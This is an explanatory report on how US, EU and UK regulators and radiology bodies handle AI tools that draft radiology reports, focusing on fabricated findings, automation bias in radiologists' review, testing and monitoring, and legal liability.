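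One of the FDA's (2026) examples is software that summarises a radiologist's findings for the report and adds a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines, for a professional to review, revise and finalise. If a radiologist dictated the 71-year-old woman's pneumonia, left effusion and broken rib, software could turn those findings into an impression and suggest a diagnosis without FDA review. The same software would need review if it opened her X-ray to measure the effusion, or if its recommendation drew on information that nobody could trace to well-accepted sources.

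Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that this reverses the 2022 position and "opens the door for many LLM use cases". The law firm Covington is more cautious. Its *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has changed only what it chooses to enforce, not its reading of the statute, so the agency could change course without a new law. The guidance also never addresses AI directly.

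A summarising tool can still fabricate a diagnosis, for example by adding "small right pneumothorax" to the impression. The FDA raised this problem in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for an advisory committee. Its example was software meant to summarise a conversation between a doctor and a patient, which might introduce a diagnosis that nobody had mentioned. Such errors make it hard to establish a product's intended use, which determines whether the FDA regulates it.

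Lotter acknowledges the risk that a professional will fail to catch a wrong recommendation. The fourth condition does little to reduce that risk, because it concerns what the software is meant to make possible. A developer can satisfy it by showing the basis for a recommendation, without measuring how often doctors read that basis or notice that the recommendation is wrong.

### The FDA's refusal to drop its own review

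Most radiology AI reaches the US market through a 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In October 2025 a petition on behalf of Harrison.ai asked the FDA to let some makers skip this step for software that detects, diagnoses or triages abnormalities. These makers would have assessed each device's risk themselves and written a plan to monitor it after launch.

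The FDA refused the 510(k) exemption on April 1, 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that one reason was the agency's experience with earlier applications. The FDA looked at every device it had cleared over several years in one category of computer-aided detection or diagnosis. It had put all of those applications on hold at some point, partly because of problems with performance tests or results, and many came from companies that already had a similar product on the market. Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, accepted that the petition described real difficulties but called the exemption inadequate and potentially harmful.

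The petition also argued that radiologists readily notice device changes that could affect safety, because they look at the images themselves. The FDA rejected this. A radiologist often doesn't know a patient's true condition at the time, so a wrong output can lead to a misdiagnosis before anyone has reason to question it. In breast screening, a doctor may need a biopsy to tell a true alarm from a false one.

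The petition did not cover drafting tools, so the refusal doesn't apply to them directly, but the same argument applies to fabricated findings that the image alone may not disprove, such as a small lung nodule on an X-ray. The refusal is the clearest official statement so far that a radiologist's presence is not enough to make an imaging device safe, and it is consistent with the experiments on automation bias.

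The FDA can clear tools that use newer kinds of models. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that in September the FDA cleared a chest X-ray tool built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. But the tool is cleared to detect suspected abnormalities and show where they are, so the FDA could evaluate it much like earlier detection software.

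### Breakthrough designations

Three developers of drafting tools received an FDA "breakthrough" designation in 2026. A company can apply at any time before it asks for permission to sell the device. It has to show, among other things, that the device offers more effective treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition. The designation gives the company easier access to FDA experts and priority review of its later applications.

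Hall (2026) reported Cognita's designation in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*. Aidoc (2026) and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the other two.

| Developer | Date | What the designation covers | Results in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognita | March | A model that drafts chest X-ray reports | Reading 18% more efficient; detection of various findings 16–65% better |
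| Aidoc | June | First Read, for four life-threatening findings on chest X-rays | None |
| Harrison.ai | November | Software that drafts radiology reports | Reporting time 49% shorter; drafts included 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist missed |

The companies reported the results in the last column themselves, from internal data or a pilot study. The results cover speed and missed abnormalities, where drafts are most likely to help. None shows how many fabricated findings the drafts contained or how many the radiologists removed.

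According to the FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program*, devices with a breakthrough designation must still meet the usual standards before they can go on sale. The designation does not mean that the FDA has found a device safe or effective. By June 30, 2026, the agency had granted 1,320 designations and authorised 210 of the devices, about 16%. That percentage isn't a success rate, because many of the other devices are recent and still in development. The FDA normally doesn't explain why a device qualified, so outsiders can't tell what evidence the agency saw.

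A designation also applies only to a particular use. Aidoc told MedTech Dive that it expects First Read to report on more than 100 findings, but the designation covers four. A hospital that sees "FDA breakthrough" in an advertisement could easily assume that the designation covers all of them.

### What the FDA has authorised, and use in research

In June, Palmer reported that the FDA had authorised no drafting tool. In September, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. Aidoc and Harrison.ai describe their tools as investigational, and Harrison.ai's announcement dates from late November.

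The spokesperson's wider claim is disputed because the FDA has cleared a product from UpDoc that uses language models to contact patients between appointments. Officials may not count it as a generative device. The consultancy Innolitics describes its design as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. Either way, UpDoc's product does not draft radiology reports.

Companies can't sell drafting tools in the United States until the FDA authorises them, but Palmer found radiology practices already using them in studies approved by institutional review boards. These boards review research on people mainly to protect the participants, and their approval does not certify that the software works. The practices include some owned by Radiology Partners, Cognita's parent company, and some of Aidoc's customers. In June, Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut was about to try First Read in its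 emergency departments and intensive care units.

Drafting tools are difficult to authorise partly because they cover so many possible findings. Makers of older software could test one abnormality at a time, but a draft might mention any of thousands of findings, each with a location, a severity and perhaps a change since the last image. Louis Blankemeier of Cognita told Palmer that testing every one "would be infeasible". Sham Sokka of DeepHealth added that drafting tools need high specificity as well as the high sensitivity that regulators have usually looked for.

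### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions about how to regulate generative AI in medical devices. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy, according to the FDA's web page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The page also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper describes. The comment period closed on October 19. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could be years away and notes that the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI led to an action plan in 2021 and to the main guidance only years after that.

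The FDA's discussion paper proposes rating each function of a device on two scales. The first is what the function does, from giving information without directing anyone ("non-directive"), to directing an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high risk, even though the software only provides information. The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating.

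Different lines of an AI draft fall in different places on this grid. The placements below are an interpretation and do not come from the FDA.

| Line in an invented draft | What it does | Consequence if false |
|---|---|---|
| "Mild wear in the spine." | Gives information | Limited |
| "Left effusion, unchanged." | Gives information, and may discourage action | Serious if the effusion is new |
| "Lung nodule. Recommend chest CT." | Directs an action | An unnecessary scan |
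| "Small right pneumothorax." | Gives information that doctors may act on quickly | Severe if it leads to a chest tube |

A tool that can write all four lines belongs near the severe end of the second scale. On the first scale it would fall between giving information and directing an action, depending on whether it makes recommendations. A developer might argue that the overall risk is lower because a radiologist edits every draft.

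The main difficulty is deciding how much credit to give the radiologist's review. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) explains that the first scale reflects the idea that as a device acts more independently, people oversee it less, and a wrong output becomes more likely to cause harm. This assumes that oversight works. If a radiologist removes 95% of fabrications, a supervised tool is much safer than an unsupervised one, but if the figure is 45%, most fabrications still reach the patient's record. The tool would have the same place on the grid in both cases. Covington adds that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence the FDA would expect for each part of the grid.

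### Testing competence before sale

The discussion paper compares approving a generative device to training and licensing a doctor. Regulators can't test a doctor on every possible patient, and the FDA says the range of inputs and outputs may be too large to test a generative device in the traditional way (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The FDA therefore suggests two stages.

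The first is benchmarking, in which the developer would run the finished product through standard tests without patients. Innolitics lists ten areas these tests could cover, several of them relevant to fabricated findings. One is whether the device expresses the right degree of uncertainty, with false confidence counted as a safety failure. Another is whether it gives consistent results when the test is repeated, although a model can repeat the same fabrication each time. Innolitics includes automation bias in the area it calls communication. A benchmark could identify wording that sounds too certain, but it can't measure how much radiologists rely on that wording unless radiologists take part.

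The second stage, clinical confirmation, could use any of five methods, which differ greatly in what they would reveal about a radiologist's checking.

| Method | How it might work for a drafting tool | Would it show whether radiologists catch fabrications? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The tool drafts reports for old images | Only if radiologists also edit the drafts |
| Shadow deployment | The tool drafts reports on current patients, but clinicians don't see them | No |
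| Standardised patient interactions | Trained actors play patients | No, because it tests conversation |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the tool's output on real cases | No, it measures errors in the drafts |
| Prospective study | Radiologists use the drafts in patient care | Yes, if someone counts the fabrications left in final reports |

The FDA says a prospective study might not always be necessary. A developer could therefore complete both stages without any evidence about the people who edit the drafts, even if the evidence about the drafts themselves is good. That would be a serious gap for a tool whose main safeguard is an editor. A retrospective study using drafts with deliberately inserted errors would fill much of this gap without exposing any patient to the tool.

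For outputs with no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice". The second comparison could mislead if it used only total errors, because a tool can reduce missed findings while adding fabricated ones.

### More uncertainty before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks before sale if the device is monitored more closely afterwards. Developers might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for gradual declines in performance.

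Innolitics argues for this exchange. A study before launch tests one version of a model on one group of patients, whereas monitoring after launch can catch failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy has campaigned for the idea since 2024 and earns money by helping developers through FDA review, but the argument has merit for software that changes often. A company that builds its product on someone else's model may not control when that model changes.

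The argument against relying on monitoring to justify a lighter review is that patients bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. The FDA made a similar argument in April, when it cited the limitations of monitoring as a reason to keep its review, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. That decision is compatible with the August paper, which only asks how much the review must settle, whereas the petition would have removed the review altogether. But the agency would have to explain why monitoring that was too weak to replace a review is strong enough to justify a lighter one. Lenz, a specialist in medical device regulation, writes that the FDA has been reluctant to accept monitoring in exchange for a lighter review of other devices.

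The value of monitoring for fabricated findings depends on what reviewers sample. To detect that radiologists have begun to check less carefully, reviewers would need to audit several thousand final reports, because reviewing drafts or repeating the benchmarks would not reveal the change. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the focus on monitoring but told MedTech Dive that current standards are too loose.

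### The European Union

Two EU laws apply to drafting tools. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnostic decisions is generally in class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause. The AI Act of 2024 treats AI devices that need this assessment as high-risk.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system, a tendency the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and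 authority.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act goes further than American law in recognising automation bias, but awareness is a weak remedy, as the warning videos in Rezazade Mehrizi's study suggest. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and does not explicitly require developers to measure that share. A notified body could still ask for such evidence, because Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively" and device law already requires makers to reduce the risk of errors in use. The Act does require more than one reviewer for some uses of remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

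Under the original Act, these duties would apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, known as the "digital omnibus", that would allow a delay until August 2, 2028. Neither date has arrived, so Article 14 does not yet bind the makers of drafting tools. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where such duties would apply only through device law.

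### The United Kingdom

Great Britain has its own device regulations and no general AI law like the EU's. Its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), works with developers on AI devices that are hard to test under existing rules through a programme called the AI Airlock. Taking part does not mean a device is approved for sale. The first group of projects included one from Philips on using generative AI to write the impression of a radiology report. This task is narrower than drafting a whole report from an image, but it raises the same question of how to detect statements that the source material does not support.

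British radiation rules separately require hospitals to make sure that someone records a clinical evaluation of every X-ray and CT exposure. This requires only that there be a reviewer, because a radiologist who signs a draft after three seconds leaves a record just as one who studies the image for three minutes does.

### Guidance from radiology colleges

Professional bodies generally leave responsibility with the doctor who signs the report. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists says in its ethical principles for AI that responsibility for decisions about care rests mainly with the doctor, together with the patient. It also recognises that manufacturers and hospitals may share responsibility, and wants the parties to record this in advance. In their joint statement, five radiology societies ask departments to evaluate AI tools locally and keep monitoring them after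 installation.

The American College of Radiology has turned similar advice into a recognition programme for hospitals, called ARCH-AI. The college expects participating hospitals to have a group that governs AI, an inventory of their AI tools and a way of monitoring the tools' performance. It also runs a registry, Assess-AI, which can compare an AI tool's results with radiologists' reports.

That comparison works for a detection tool if the radiologist writes the report independently, but it is much less informative for a drafting tool, because the final report begins as the tool's own text. If a radiologist fails to remove a fabricated pneumothorax, the draft and the final report agree, and the error counts as a success. A department that wants to follow the colleges' advice on monitoring would therefore need a reviewer who reads the image without seeing the draft.

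### Who pays when a fabrication gets through?

A radiologist who signs a report is normally responsible for it, even if another person or an AI wrote the first draft. In an American malpractice case, the jury decides whether the radiologist provided reasonable care. Few if any courts have considered AI-drafted reports, so the best evidence about how juries might react comes from experiments by Michael Bernstein and colleagues.

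In one study, more than 1,300 American adults received a description of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, about 73% when an AI tool had found the bleed, and 50% when the AI had missed it too. Participants blamed the radiologist less for disagreeing with the tool when they were told how often its alarms were false.

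These results give radiologists a legal reason to leave a doubtful finding in the report. If they delete "small right pneumothorax" and it turns out to be real, the stored draft shows that they overruled a correct AI finding. Keeping a false finding may lead to an unnecessary test, but the patient is less likely to sue. Two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment gave a similar reason for following up marks they doubted.

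In a later experiment, the radiologist again missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. About three-quarters of mock jurors held the radiologist responsible after a single reading of the scan with the AI's result available. Just over half did so when the radiologist had read the scan first without the AI and then again with it.

Reading twice may therefore protect radiologists in court more reliably than it protects patients. The experiments on reading order found only small or uncertain reductions in how often people followed wrong advice. A jury might reasonably see a second reading as a sign of care, but a hospital that adopted the practice for legal reasons would still need to check whether it removes fabrications.

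The mock jurors read short summaries and decided without hearing lawyers or experts or discussing the case with one another. Both experiments also concerned abnormalities that the radiologist missed. A patient harmed by a fabricated finding would instead complain that the radiologist approved something that examining the image should have ruled out. Software logs could be important evidence in such a case, since they might show that the radiologist had the image open for only a few seconds.

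The patient might also sue the company that made the software. A revised EU directive on product liability explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It can also make defects easier to prove in technically complex cases. The vendor would probably reply that its tool produces drafts and that the radiologist was responsible for removing the error. To judge that defence, a court would want evidence of how many such errors radiologists remove when they use the tool as instructed, which regulators have so far not required.
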